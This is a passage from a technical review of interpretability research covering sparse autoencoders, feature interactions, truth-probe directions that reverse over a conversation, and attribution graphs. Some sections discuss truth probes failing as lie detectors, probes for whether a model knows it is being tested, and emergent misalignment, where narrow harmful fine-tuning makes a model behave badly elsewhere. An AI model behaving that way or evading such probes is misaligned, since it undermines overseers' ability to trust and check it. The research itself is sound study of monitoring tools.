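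PolySAE's latents are therefore more useful individually, at least in small models. But a standard SAE may contain much of the same information spread over more latents. When the researchers allowed five latents per task, the standard SAEs usually improved more than PolySAE did. They report that PolySAE's average lead fell to between 5 and 6 points, and that the standard SAE overtook PolySAE for one of the three designs on Gemma.

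The products did not improve the reconstruction. Of the 12 comparisons, PolySAE had a higher error in seven, a lower one in three and the same in two, and all the differences were small. PolySAE becomes a standard SAE when the products are set to zero, so its error should have been lower if activations contained much structure that a sum of 16,384 latents could not express. Interactions may still exist, because a standard SAE can use one latent for Starbucks and reconstruct the word just as well.

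The researchers also checked whether PolySAE had merely learned which latents tend to occur together. On GPT-2, the correlation between the size of each pair's direction and how often both latents were active on the same token was only 0.06. A standard SAE has no interaction weights, so they used the covariance between latents' strengths instead, and its correlation with co-occurrence was 0.82.

The 0.06 correlation is good evidence that the weights do not simply record how often latents occur together. The 0.82 correlation is less informative, because covariance is calculated from how latents vary together, so we would expect it to follow co-occurrence. A low correlation does not show that the weights are meaningful, since random weights would have one too.

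To find out how many interactions make sense, Koromilas and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score 70,000 of the stronger pairs, and 8,550 of them (12 percent) scored above 0.9. However, the scores measured how well sentences in which both latents were active matched the combined concept. GPT-4o-mini had no information about what the pair's direction does. A sentence about Canadian oil would match "Canada" and "oil" whether or not the two latents interact.

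A steering experiment on GPT-2 comes closer to testing the model itself. The researchers added the directions of two latents and measured whether this made the model more likely to produce a word for the combination. With "Canada" and "oil", PolySAE's directions led the model to write about the Keystone XL pipeline, while a standard SAE's directions led it to write about the Trans Mountain pipeline. PolySAE did better on average for 21 of 27 concepts. But the researchers did not add PolySAE's direction for the pair. The result suggests that PolySAE learns better single directions, but the experiment does not test whether the model uses the interactions.

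The Starbucks example can be explained by adding features. Koromilas and colleagues describe the extra direction as representing a brand, and in the standard SAE, a latent for "Apple" and "Google" was active on the word "Starbucks". "Coffee" plus "company" is a reasonable description of Starbucks, so the explanation doesn't require multiplying features.

### From a failed proof to a measure of interaction

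PolySAE looks for interactions within an activation, but interactions can also arise when the next layer processes that activation, as in the ReLU example. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures this second kind with a crosscoder, an SAE that covers several layers. The crosscoder combines the activations from all the layers into one list of latent strengths and uses that list to reconstruct each layer's activations. Each latent therefore has a direction at every layer, and a researcher can compare what the crosscoder predicts for a layer with what the network computes there.

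The measure comes from work on compact proofs. Running a network on every example in a dataset proves how well it performs on that dataset, but this proof is as long as the whole computation. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to write a shorter one. A shorter proof with a tighter guarantee indicates a better explanation.

A proof based on a crosscoder goes through the network one layer at a time. It begins with the crosscoder's reconstruction of one layer, calculates what the next layer would do with it, and limits how far the result can be from the crosscoder's reconstruction of that next layer. To keep the proof short, it treats each latent separately. If F is the layer's output with all the latents present and gᵥ is the predicted effect of latent v without the others, part of the error is

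‖ F − Σ gᵥ ‖.

The error is the size of the difference between the latents' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. The researchers could not make it small enough for a useful proof, but they realised that it measures how much the latents interact.

They then worked out a simple version for the layers made of neurons. Suppose three latents contribute 3, 1 and 1 to a neuron's input. The largest, called the dominant latent, has a 60 percent share. The short proof treats the neuron as if only this latent were present, so the other two add to the possible error. The interaction metric between the dominant latent and another latent is the size of the other latent's contribution, times how strongly the neuron affects the layer's output, divided by a constant that makes layers comparable.

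This metric is an upper limit on the interaction, so it can be too high. With contributions of 3, 1 and 1 and no constant, ReLU leaves the total of 5 unchanged, so the three effects add up and there is no interaction, but the metric still counts the two smaller contributions as interaction. The researchers also used the Shapley-Taylor index, which calculates the interaction between two latents from the four combinations of each being present or absent, then averages it over different sets of other latents. It is much slower to compute but led to similar conclusions.

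### Training a crosscoder to have fewer interactions

The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant latent's average share of a neuron's input was 30 percent. Training crosscoders with a penalty on the other latents' contributions raised this share to 60 percent with almost no loss in reconstruction. A stronger penalty raised it to 92 percent, but the reconstruction error was 25 percent higher.

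The researchers also tested whether the dominant latents accounted for most of the reconstruction's performance. In the model's second layer, they kept only the dominant latent at each neuron. With a moderate penalty, this retained 63 percent of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10 percent for the ordinary crosscoder. Different neurons can have different dominant latents, so many latents may still be involved in processing one token.

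Only the dictionary differed between the two cases, so much of the interaction in the ordinary crosscoder came from how the researchers had divided the activations into latents. This resembles Zhao and Stormo's finding that better-fitted matrices could account for most of the secondary motifs. The penalized latents were also about as easy to label as the ordinary ones.

The penalty worked less well on a small transformer trained to do modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Earlier work had shown that each neuron in this network combines at least a sine and a cosine component, and that the network needs both. When the dominant latent's share went above 60 percent, the reconstruction broke down. This would be expected if the interactions were real, and it makes the result for the story model more convincing.

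A crosscoder can also satisfy the penalty by learning a single latent for "a and b". At the neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), separate latents for a and b each supply half of the input. The single latent would supply all of it, so the measured interaction would disappear even though the neuron would still be combining two features. Good labels would not reveal this, because "red triangle" is as easy to label as "red".

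The pairs with the highest scores also suggest that the metric partly measures flaws in the dictionary. In a strongly penalized crosscoder, the top pair was a latent for "liked" and one for "loved", and another high-scoring pair was two latents for the word "to". Each pair may be one feature split in two. In the ordinary crosscoder, the eight strongest pairs all included the same latent, which had a vague label about conflict and plot twists. A latent that contributes a little to everything would score as interacting with everything.

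Most of these results come from very small models. The researchers found a similar trade-off between concentration and reconstruction in models with up to a billion parameters, but they did not repeat all the other tests there. Their formula covers layers of neurons but not attention or normalization, so they cannot yet measure all the interactions in a transformer. Their proof method gives a meaningful guarantee for a single layer of neurons but not for a whole network.

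### Do the effects on behaviour add up?

A direct way to test additivity is to remove latents from a larger model, separately and together, and compare the effects. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) did this with Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on six behaviours, including copying, matching a verb to its subject and recalling facts. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and subtracted different combinations of them from the activation, leaving everything else unchanged.

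Sixteen latents have 65,536 possible combinations, so the researchers tried 384 of them. They used 256 to fit two models of the results and the other 128 to test the models. The additive model had a starting value and one effect per latent. The pairwise model also had an interaction for each of the 120 pairs.

The additive model already ranked the test combinations very well, with an average correlation of 0.978 with the actual ranking. Adding pairwise terms raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 pairings of a model and a behaviour. Replacing the pairwise terms with an equal number of randomly chosen three-way terms gave worse predictions, so the improvement did not come just from having more parameters.

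Ma and colleagues also checked whether an arbitrary set of directions would have done as well. They mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new vectors that had the same total and covered the same part of activation space. In every comparison, the SAE's latents had more additive effects than the mixed vectors. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the additive model typically left about 2 percent of the variation unexplained with the SAE's latents and 12 percent with the mixed vectors. This is some of the best evidence that SAE directions are good units for describing a model's behaviour, even though the units interact.

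Additivity worked much less well for steering. The researchers tried 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions in Llama and measured the overall effect on 1,400 exam questions. The additive model's ranking of the combinations had a correlation of only 0.587 with the actual ranking, and the model left 64 percent of the variation unexplained. Adding pairwise terms raised the correlation to 0.779 but still left 39 percent of the variation unexplained.

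The size of the changes may partly explain the difference. Removing latents that are already active keeps the activation fairly close to one the model would normally produce, whereas adding many directions at once can push it far away. In the removal experiments, subtracting only half of each contribution made the effects more additive in eight of nine settings. Researchers can therefore often study latents separately to learn which ones matter for a prompt, but the separate effects of steering directions poorly predict their combined effect.

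Reconstruction quality does not show which SAEs have additive effects. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 3 1B and found that the reconstruction error on a prompt was almost unrelated to how well the additive model could choose the best combination.

### Compound latents

An SAE's latent for a combination, such as "red triangle", may reflect a real interaction between features, or it may exist only because the sparsity penalty favours using fewer latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the penalty explains many of these compound latents.

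Leask and colleagues tested whether compound latents break down into simpler parts. They trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, to rebuild the direction of each of 49,152 latents from a GPT-2 SAE, using a few of 2,304 more basic directions. A latent for Albert Einstein combined directions for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. The basic directions were similar to latents in a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2.

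If the Einstein direction is close to a sum of these parts, the latent is shorthand for several features that are present together, with no interaction between them. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the latents' directions on average. The remaining variance could include real interactions, but 2,304 directions may also be too few to describe so many latents.

A badly fitted dictionary can make features appear to interact when they don't. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made artificial activations by adding up four features with perpendicular directions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. They then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only when feature 0 did. The SAE folded feature 0 into the latent for feature 1, which let it represent both features with one active latent,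 and the latent for feature 0 no longer responded when both were present. A researcher who saw only the latents might conclude that feature 1 suppresses feature 0, although the activations were exact sums of the features.

This problem, called feature absorption, may not explain what happens in real models. When Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to a noun, typically 20 to 60 percent of the noun's latents switched off. SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed much the same pattern, which suggests that absorption isn't the main cause. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that overlap between the latents' directions is enough to explain it. This makes a real interaction between features more plausible, though other flaws in the dictionary could still be responsible.

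Activations are sometimes not enough to determine whether a direction represents one feature or a combination of features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders et al., 2024) describes SAEs trained on data in which two kinds of feature always occurred in pairs. The SAEs learned the pairs. Commenters pointed out that the pairs were the natural units of the first dataset, and Anders agreed that the intended features were not the true ones. If blue things are always square and square things are always blue, "blue square" is as good a description as "blue" and "square". To separate "blue" from "square", a researcher needs examples in which each occurs without the other.

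### Telling an interaction from a poor dictionary

Suppose an SAE has latents for "star", "coffee", "company" and "Starbucks". A researcher could first check how much of the "Starbucks" direction the other latents explain. If "coffee" and "company" explain nearly all of it, "Starbucks" is a compound latent with no interaction. Otherwise, the researcher would need to check whether the remainder also occurs with other companies or other kinds of coffee. If it does, the dictionary is probably missing an ordinary feature. If the remainder occurs only with the combination, it is a better candidate for an interaction.

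The next step would be to test the candidate in the model. For PolySAE, a researcher could remove the direction for "star" and "coffee" together, keep the two separate directions, and check whether the model still writes about Starbucks. To test for an interaction in later layers, the researcher could compare the model's output with neither direction added, with each added alone, and with both added, as in the two-by-two table. Measuring the output in log odds would reduce the risk of mistaking saturation for an interaction.

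A real interaction should also appear when the researcher trains SAEs of other sizes or with other penalties. If it doesn't, it was probably an artifact of how the first SAE fit the data. But if it disappears only because the new SAE has a compound latent in its place, it may still be real, and the researcher would have to repeat the earlier tests on that latent.

Artificial data could show how often a method finds interactions that are not there. Badis and colleagues did something similar when they checked whether long motifs would produce false secondary ones. A good test for PolySAE would be Chanin and colleagues' data, in which features occur together but their effects only add. If PolySAE learned a large interaction between features 0 and 1 in that data, then large interaction weights in GPT-2 would not be strong evidence that the model combines features non-additively.

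## Does a direction keep its meaning when the context changes?

The tests in the previous section assume that a direction for "coffee" stands for coffee in every text. Researchers usually find a direction with one kind of text and then rely on it in another. For example, they may fit a probe to short true and false statements and hope it will detect lies in a long conversation.

A direction keeps its meaning if high strength along it indicates the same feature in every context. The strength itself can vary with context. A latent for finance should be strong on "bank" in a sentence about loans and weak in one about a river. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) depends on directions keeping their meaning because it has one direction and one label per latent and applies them to every token of every text. If a direction stood for different features in different contexts, the SAE might still reconstruct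 the model's activations well, but the label would sometimes be wrong.

Some evidence suggests that a direction keeps its meaning when the context changes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes fitted to simple factual statements in Llama 3.1 8B also worked on statements that join two facts with "and" or "or". Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, checking whether a direction for factuality still works at the end of a conversation.

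### A "factuality" direction in Gemma 3

The researchers studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. They then removed ambiguous questions by hand. Because "yes" and "no" were correct equally often, a probe could not succeed just by detecting the word "yes".

They added both possible answers to each question and recorded the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token. This gave them an activation for the false answer even when the model would not have chosen it. They then fitted a logistic regression to generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and kept 10 percent of the questions for testing. The regression gives each answer a score φ, which should be higher for factual answers. The margin adds up the differences:

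margin = Σ [ φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, false answer) ]

Suppose "No" scores 3 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2. The question then contributes 5 to the margin. If a conversation changed the scores to −1 and 2, the question would contribute −3, and the probe would rank the false answer first. If both scores fell by 4, the contribution would still be 5, because a shift that affects both answers equally doesn't change the margin.

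### Opposite day

In the first test, a user tells the model that it is "opposite day", asks for the opposite of every real answer, and gives two example questions with false answers. Without this prompt, the direction cleanly separated factual from false answers to the test questions. The separation shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples. A direction for ethics also reversed, and Lampinen and colleagues saw the same reversals in Qwen3 14B, a model from a different family.

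The prompt also reduced the share of general questions that Gemma answered factually from 99.0 percent to 11.8 percent. In ordinary use, the factual answer is nearly always the one the model is supposed to give, so the probe may have learned to detect the expected answer rather than the factual one.

To separate factual answers from Gemma's own answers, the researchers refitted the direction on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the true answers as factual. If half the questions had the prompt, Gemma's own answer would be factual only about 55 percent of the time, so a probe that detected only Gemma's own answer would do little better than chance. The researchers used the refitted direction in their main experiments.

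### Replaying a conversation

They tested it on two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. They gave Gemma each conversation as though it had taken part, then asked generic questions and questions about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?"

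For the generic questions, the factual answers still scored higher at the end of both conversations. For the questions about the topic, the order reversed and the margin became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered factually:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General facts** | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
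| **Consciousness** | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| **Chakras** | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

The chakra result is easier to interpret than the one on machine consciousness, because people disagree about some of the "factual" answers on machine consciousness. The generic questions also stayed stable partly because the researchers chose a layer where the probe worked well on them, including after the conversations. But the topic questions also reversed in most other layers where the researchers could read factuality reliably. With Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that finds a direction without labelled answers, accuracy often fell below chance after a conversation even on generic questions.

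The reversal happened even when Gemma did not write any of the conversation. The results were similar when the researchers gave Gemma the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let it write the replies. In a script where two models argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing.

Stories changed the scores much less than the conversations did. A story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed them, and a story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed them only somewhat more. The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4B version changed little.

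The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction, at the token before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer was "yes". With no conversation, pushing the activation along this direction made Gemma more likely to say "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to say "no" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, steering worked as usual. So a steering direction that works in one long conversation may fail in another. But this was not the direction used in the main experiment, so the result does not show that the factuality direction controls Gemma's answers.

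### Did the direction's meaning change?

The reversal has at least three possible explanations. The direction may have changed meaning during the conversation. It may still represent what the model treats as true, but the conversation changed which claims the model treats as true. Or the probe may only ever have measured something that correlated with factuality in the training questions.

The generic questions are good evidence against a general change of meaning, which should have affected them too. The direction's meaning could have changed for one topic only, but that would be hard to distinguish from a change in what the model treats as true about that topic. Researchers could fit a new probe within the conversation to see whether another direction still separates the factual answers. If no linear probe worked, a nonlinear one still might, as Lee and colleagues point out.

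In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) computed truth directions in four models, with and without relevant context. For each statement, they subtracted the activation that produces a false completion from the one that produces a true completion. The directions with and without context were nearly perpendicular in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers, but never matched exactly. The angle between them was larger when the context contradicted what the model had learned in training.

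This suggests that context can rotate a direction as well as move activations along it. But the researchers produced the two completions by instructing the model to support or refute the statement, so each vector includes everything that differs between those instructions. Some of the rotation may be unrelated to truth.

### Did the model's role change?

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model's activations change to fit the role it is playing. This accounts for the swings during the argument and the weaker effect of stories. It also fits the result of a follow-up test. When they added one more exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the model criticized its earlier replies, the scores for the chakra questions moved part of the way back.

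Other studies show that truth directions respond to context in ways that affect later processing. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave models a premise, such as that four children are playing in water, and then a conclusion, such as that the children are wet. Relevant premises raised or lowered the conclusion's score along the truth direction as they should. When the researchers shifted a premise's activation towards "false", the scores of conclusions that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. The models evidently used information along this direction to assess the conclusion.

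*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests why context might have this effect. True sentences tend to appear near other true sentences, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can use earlier sentences to predict whether the next one will be true. In tests on existing models, a correct continuation was less likely after two false sentences than after one true sentence. But this can't be the whole explanation, because it implies that the chakra conversation would also make generic facts look false, which did not happen.

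Role-play does not always change truth scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and compared false statements the figure would have believed with false statements he or she would have rejected. Prompting the model to play the role changed what it said, but on the truth probe the statements the figure would have believed scored only slightly higher than the others and did not reach the range of true statements. Fine-tuning the model on in-character answers shifted the scores of the believed statements by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

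It is unclear why Gemma's scores reversed while Llama's barely moved. The models, probes and conversations all differ. In the chakra conversation, the model repeatedly makes the claims that the questions are about, whereas a prompt about Darwin mainly describes a character. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed the statements in the model's own turn, so it probably does not matter much who makes them.

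They found larger changes with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in other areas too. The scores of false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities moved by 0.28 towards "true". The truth direction also rotated, to a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original. Here the researchers could distinguish the rotation from the shift in scores because they fitted a new probe to the fine-tuned model. Because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, this result does not show that a conversation rotates the direction as much.

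A changed score also does not prove that the model held a different belief earlier. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this point about experiments that repeatedly ask a model which secret word it has chosen. The model may not have settled on a word before the question, so each reply shows only which word it favours at that moment. Lampinen and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their questions may have affected the role Gemma was playing.

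### Did the probe measure factuality at all?

A test has construct validity, a term from psychology, if it measures what its name suggests. Accuracy alone cannot establish this. Let T be 1 for a factual answer and 0 for a false one, and let N be 1 for an answer that fits the model's role and 0 for one that does not. If T and N always agree in the training questions, a probe that computes T and one that computes T + 2N are equally accurate on those questions. But if the role later calls for a false answer, the second probe scores the false answer higher than the factual one, 2 to 1.

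Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, found this kind of mixing in real probes. Klein trained probes to detect whether restaurant reviews were positive about the service, using reviews in which opinions of the service and the food usually agreed. For Qwen2.5 7B, some probes had accuracy statistically equivalent to the best. Changing only the opinion of the food moved these probes' service scores between 54 and 83 percent of the way to the other class. Training on reviews in which the two opinions were unrelated greatly reduced the effect.

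The opposite-day refit is a similar remedy, and it makes the simplest version of this explanation unlikely. But it breaks the link between truth and the expected answer only when the user openly asks for false answers. In the chakra conversation, the model presents its claims as sincere. A probe that detected what the model presents as sincere could therefore pass the opposite-day test and still reverse on chakras.

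The wording of the training prompts can also change a direction greatly. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions for whether a model is being tested, using 36 pairs of prompts with the same task text. Two directions from the same pair of prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but two from different pairs averaged 0.37. With one pair, larger Qwen2.5 models appeared more aware of being tested, and with another they appeared less aware. Lampinen and colleagues used a single opposite-day prompt, so they could not tell how much their direction depended on its wording.

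*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) gives direct evidence that a correctness probe can pick up something other than correctness once a conversation continues. Tran fitted a probe to a model's first answers to trivia questions, then applied it unchanged after the user replied. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but it also rose by about 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the user just asked again and the model repeated a mistake. The probe seemed to respond to the model keeping an answer, whether or not it was right. The effect was smaller in Llama 3 8B, and four other models did not show it reliably on new questions.

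Irrelevant text can also affect truth probes. In some of the tests by Schouten and colleagues, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters moved the score about as much as a relevant premise did. When the training data included premises, irrelevant text moved the score roughly 40 to 80 percent as much as a relevant premise did for Llama 2 7B. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes in early layers mostly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, and rank negated statements the wrong way round. Neither problem easily explains the reversals in Gemma, because the generic questions came after the same text and the researchers used later layers.

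The evidence best fits a direction that tracks which answer is true according to the role the model is playing. One could call this a stable direction for what the model currently treats as true, or a poor probe for factuality. The choice of description matters for a theory of what the model represents, but a lie detector using this direction would fail either way, because it would mark the false claims about chakras as factual.

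### The comparison with a DNA motif

Steering with the same direction made "yes" more likely in one context and "no" more likely in another. Like the DNA motifs described earlier, the direction had an effect that depended on its surroundings.

The comparison between motifs and directions works for effects but not for meaning. A motif has the same letters wherever it occurs, and a biologist can read them without knowing what they do. If the effect changes, the biologist knows the cause lies outside the motif. A direction's numbers are fixed too, but a researcher has to infer from texts which feature they stand for. When the scores reverse, the feature may have changed or the inference may have been wrong. Biologists can also measure a motif's effect in a cell, whereas nobody has an independent measurement of what Gemma treats as true.

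### Dictionaries that model time

SAEs make a further assumption about context, which Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, derived from the way researchers train them. The training objective adds up a separate reconstruction error and a separate penalty for each token. In terms of probability, adding penalties amounts to multiplying probabilities. If zₜ is the list of strengths at token t, the SAE in effect assumes that

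P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T).

A story about a trial is likely to remain about a trial for many sentences, so knowing which latents are active on one token should help predict which are active on the next, but an SAE assumes that it does not. In two language models, the activations of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80 percent of the variance in the current token's activation. Activations also varied along more dimensions later in a text, although an SAE assumes that about the same number of latents is enough at every position. Where that number is too small, the SAE may break up a feature's shape in the way that Bhalla and colleagues observed.

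The independence assumption affects training, but a latent can still stay active across a whole paragraph. Independence is also a separate assumption from the one that directions keep their meaning. A latent for trials could be active on every token of a story, which would violate independence, and still mean the same thing throughout.

Lubana and colleagues proposed an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis. It splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new:

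xₜ = predictable part + novel part

An attention step uses earlier tokens to compute the predictable part of an activation, and an ordinary SAE describes the rest. Both parts use the same dictionary of directions. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, the method explained about as much variance as the best standard SAEs (on stories, for example, 73 percent versus 72).

In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable part was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. In chat transcripts, it separated the user's words from the assistant's. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, SAE latents grouped the words according to the misleading first reading, while the predictable part grouped them according to the correct one. The novel part behaved much like an ordinary SAE, and the researchers could label its latents in the usual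 way.

Some of these results may only reflect smoothness. The predictable part changes slowly, so neighbouring tokens look similar, and tokens from the same event are usually neighbours. A test in which the researchers edited activations is more informative. They gave the model a long random walk through a network of words, and it learned which words were connected. When they replaced the predictable part with that of another word, the model's next prediction changed as expected for four of nine words, which no other method they tried could achieve.

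Other SAEs account for time differently. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a training term that keeps some latents similar on adjacent tokens, so that they capture broad topics, and lets the rest follow individual words. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that activations often keep a signal along a latent's direction after the token that activated the latent, and that this signal fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

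These methods describe how features persist, but Temporal Feature Analysis still uses the same directions at every position. If a direction changed meaning halfway through a conversation, its dictionary could not record the change. The predictable part might help a researcher notice that the model had taken on a new role and that a probe needed rechecking. Training latents to stay similar between tokens could also smooth over real changes that happen as fast as the ones in Gemma's argument about consciousness.

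## Can a list of features express a computation?

Even if every direction in a dictionary kept its meaning in every context, the dictionary would describe what a network represents but not how the network uses it. Two networks could have the same list of features and run different algorithms on those features.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe what may be such a case in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained small networks on modular addition, or clock arithmetic. The networks usually arranged the numbers around circles, so the features of the two inputs were similar across networks. The researchers used 59 numbers, but the idea is easier to follow with 12.

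The Clock algorithm adds angles. To add 10 and 3, it adds 300 degrees and 90 degrees to get 390, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre of the circle at 15 degrees, and so do the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 1, such as 6 and 7. The network then only has to identify the line the midpoint is on.

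The Clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates, while the Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. The two algorithms also make different mistakes. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the Pizza algorithm cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10.

Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in a network whose attention always gave the two inputs equal weight. When they kept only one of its circles, accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers a certain distance apart. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the outputs, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the distance between the numbers, which fits the Clock algorithm.

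Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They downloaded two of the original networks, one of each kind, and looked at groups of neurons in the layer after attention. In both networks, the neurons' inputs formed the flat disc that results from adding two points on a circle, as the Pizza algorithm does. They concluded that both kinds of network use the same algorithm and that the Clock algorithm does not arise naturally. If so, this pair of networks is not an example of the same features with different computations. But both teams had to study what the networks did next, because they could not tell which algorithm a network used from the circles alone.

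### The missing product

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied ordinary addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On problems up to 99 + 99, they answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent correctly, respectively. The models represent each number partly as a position along a line and partly as positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, a number's position depends only on its last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combined shape a helix.

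They propose that the models combine two numbers with the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

where a and b are the numbers' angles on one of the circles. Take 3 + 4 on the circle that repeats every 10, where each number is 36 degrees from the next. The angles are 108 and 144 degrees, so the formula gives (−0.31)(−0.81) − (0.95)(0.59) = −0.31. This is the cosine of 252 degrees, the position of 7.

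A list of active latents could include the positions of 3 and 4 and, in a later layer, the position of 7, but it would not include the multiplication. An additive formula cannot replace the multiplication, because the effect of cos a depends on cos b. When b is 4, cos b is negative, so raising cos a alone lowers the result. When b is 1, cos b is 0.81, so the same change raises the result.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a problem given to GPT-J, then replaced the new number's activation with a fitted helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21. Substituting the real activation raised it by 8.34, so the helix reproduced about 86 percent of the effect. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised the score by only 3.09.

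Kantamneni and Tegmark then found that about 1 percent of GPT-J's neurons were enough to complete 80 percent of the prompts. When they replaced these neurons' inputs with values predicted from the helices, the model kept about 75 percent of that performance.

However, they could not find the multiplication itself. They know how GPT-J represents the inputs and the sum, and they have good evidence that layers 14 to 18 compute the sum from the inputs, but the identity is only a hypothesis about how they do it. A different procedure could start and end with the same features. The evidence was also weaker in Llama, which may use additional methods.

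### Connecting latents in a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs as an attempt to supply the missing steps. A graph's nodes are the tokens of one prompt, the latents active on it and the possible outputs. Its connections show how much each node contributed to later ones. The latents come from a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE) but learns to predict the output of the model's layers of neurons instead of rebuilding an activation. Researchers can therefore replace those layers with the transcoder and follow the effects of each latent.

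The connection from latent s to latent t has the value

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the strength of s and w is the weight between the two latents on that prompt. The input to t is the sum of its incoming connections. To make the effects add up in this way, the researchers fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token receives from the others, at their values for that prompt. They also add correction terms for whatever the transcoder fails to predict.

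A graph like this can still represent some interactions, because a latent is active only if its total input passes a threshold. For the problem 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku handled the last digits while others estimated the size of the sum. The last-digit path included a latent for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which fed into latents for sums ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which changed the last digit but not the estimate of the size.

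The path needs an intermediate latent because a latent that adds up separate inputs from two numbers cannot detect a sum of 5 in one step. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. For the same reason, a position weight matrix cannot score AA and TT above both AT and TA.

Latents for pairs of digits work like entries in a lookup table. A full table would have 55 pairs and give the same last digits as the trigonometric formula, but a reader would have to work out the rule from the entries. The two accounts of addition may describe similar structure, since a circle that repeats every 10 also encodes the last digit.

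### What fixed attention leaves out

Attention involves a multiplication that the graph does not show. A token receives information from an earlier token, multiplied by an attention weight. Suppose feature A has a strength of 2 on an earlier token, and feature B on the current token raises the attention weight from 0.1 to 0.9. A's contribution then rises from 0.2 to 1.8. If a researcher fixes the weight at 0.9, the graph has a connection of 1.8 from A and none from B, even though removing B would reduce A's contribution to 0.2.

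The usual checks would not reveal this. When Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing the strengths of latents, they also kept the attention patterns fixed, so they could not observe any effect that depended on a change in attention.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts. In one example, a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph correctly showed a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the output, but it did not explain why the model chose that word over another.

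Their solution is to break down the attention scores, from which the model calculates the weights. An attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in each attention step, computes a score by multiplying the current token's activation with an earlier token's. If each activation is a sum of latents, then apart from bias and error terms,

score = Σ fᵢ gⱼ mᵢⱼ

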